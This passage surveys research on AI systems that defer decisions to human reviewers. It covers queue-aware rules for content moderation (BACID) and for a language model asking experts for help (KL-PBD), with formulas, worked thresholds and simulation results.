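Operators in that model never have a queue, because the program assigns them again at each step, but people who check an AI system's decisions often do. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) reports that Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million per reviewer.

In their model, an AI system immediately keeps or removes each new post and may also send it to human reviewers, who can reverse the decision. Scerri and colleagues had suggested reversible decisions as an extension of their own model. The system doesn't have to wait for a reviewer before acting, but a wrong decision does harm until a reviewer corrects it or people stop viewing the post.

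Many platforms send a post for review if its estimated harmfulness falls between two fixed limits. Lykouris and Weng's rule, BACID, also takes the queue into account. It sends a post for review if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q.

Here r is the expected loss in each period from the AI's best guess, ℓ is the number of periods people view the post, and Q is the number of similar posts already waiting. The weight β sets how much a correct decision matters compared with keeping the queue short. If β is 0.03 and ℓ is 500, a borderline type of post with an r of 0.35 goes to review if five or fewer are waiting. A usually harmless type, with an r of 0.08, goes to review only if one or none is waiting.

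Lykouris and Weng simulated 500,000 periods in which posts always arrived faster than people could review them and the number of reviewers regularly fell from nine to two. BACID's regret stayed close to zero. Rules that ignored the queue did much worse, including one that adjusted to the current arrival rate and number of reviewers.

The queue also affects what the AI can learn, because only reviewed posts provide feedback. In another simulation, 95% of one type of post was harmful, but the AI didn't know this at first. Another type was harder to judge, stayed visible ten times as long, and had filled the queue before the first type appeared. An optimistic learner, loosely similar to UCRL2-MC, reviewed none of the harmful type in 100,000 periods and so never learned to remove them. Its calculation counted the benefit of correcting each post but not what the review would teach it about later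 posts. Lykouris and Weng fixed this by reserving one priority place in the queue for posts whose type the AI still knew too little about.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, applied similar ideas to a language model that can pass questions to a pool of experts. They modeled the choice as an MDP whose state is the number of questions waiting and the model's confidence in its current answer. The marginal cost of asking, M, is the expert's fee plus the expected increase in all future costs from lengthening the queue. It includes the harm to later questions, which the agent with the minor question ignored. If a wrong answer costs c, the system should ask when the model's chance of being right is below 1 − M/c.

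In their experiments, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for asking, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. The experts had a 35% chance of finishing a question in any round. It follows that in the last round, the system should ask if the model's chance of being right is below 69% with an empty queue, 35% with four questions waiting, or 9% with seven. These limits are no higher in earlier rounds, because a longer queue can also delay future questions.

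The system has to learn how far to trust the model's confidence, which Saketos and colleagues measured by how many of 20 attempts gave the same answer. Their algorithm, KL-PBD, starts with a pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy at each confidence level, so it asks for help more often at first and gets the feedback it needs to improve the estimate. A learner that used the plain average could stop asking after a few lucky answers.

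They tested this on two sets of mathematics questions and one of medical questions, with two small Qwen models. On mathematics, taking the confidence score at face value worked about as well as KL-PBD over 100,000 questions. On medical questions, the score was nearly useless. Even when all 20 attempts agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. Taking the score at face value on these questions led to 20 to 65 times the regret of a less cautious version of KL-PBD. Accounting for the queue also greatly reduced regret when experts were slow, but made no difference when experts answered every question before the next one arrived.

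Both papers assume that experts are always right, however long their queue, so neither method allows for reviewers who approve things out of habit.

Saketos and colleagues also never let an agent withdraw a question once it is in the queue. This loses little in their model, where each minute of waiting does the same harm, because a question that was worth asking usually gets closer to an answer as the queue moves. In a meeting room, where each minute of waiting does more harm than the last, an agent would still need the option to leave the queue and decide alone.
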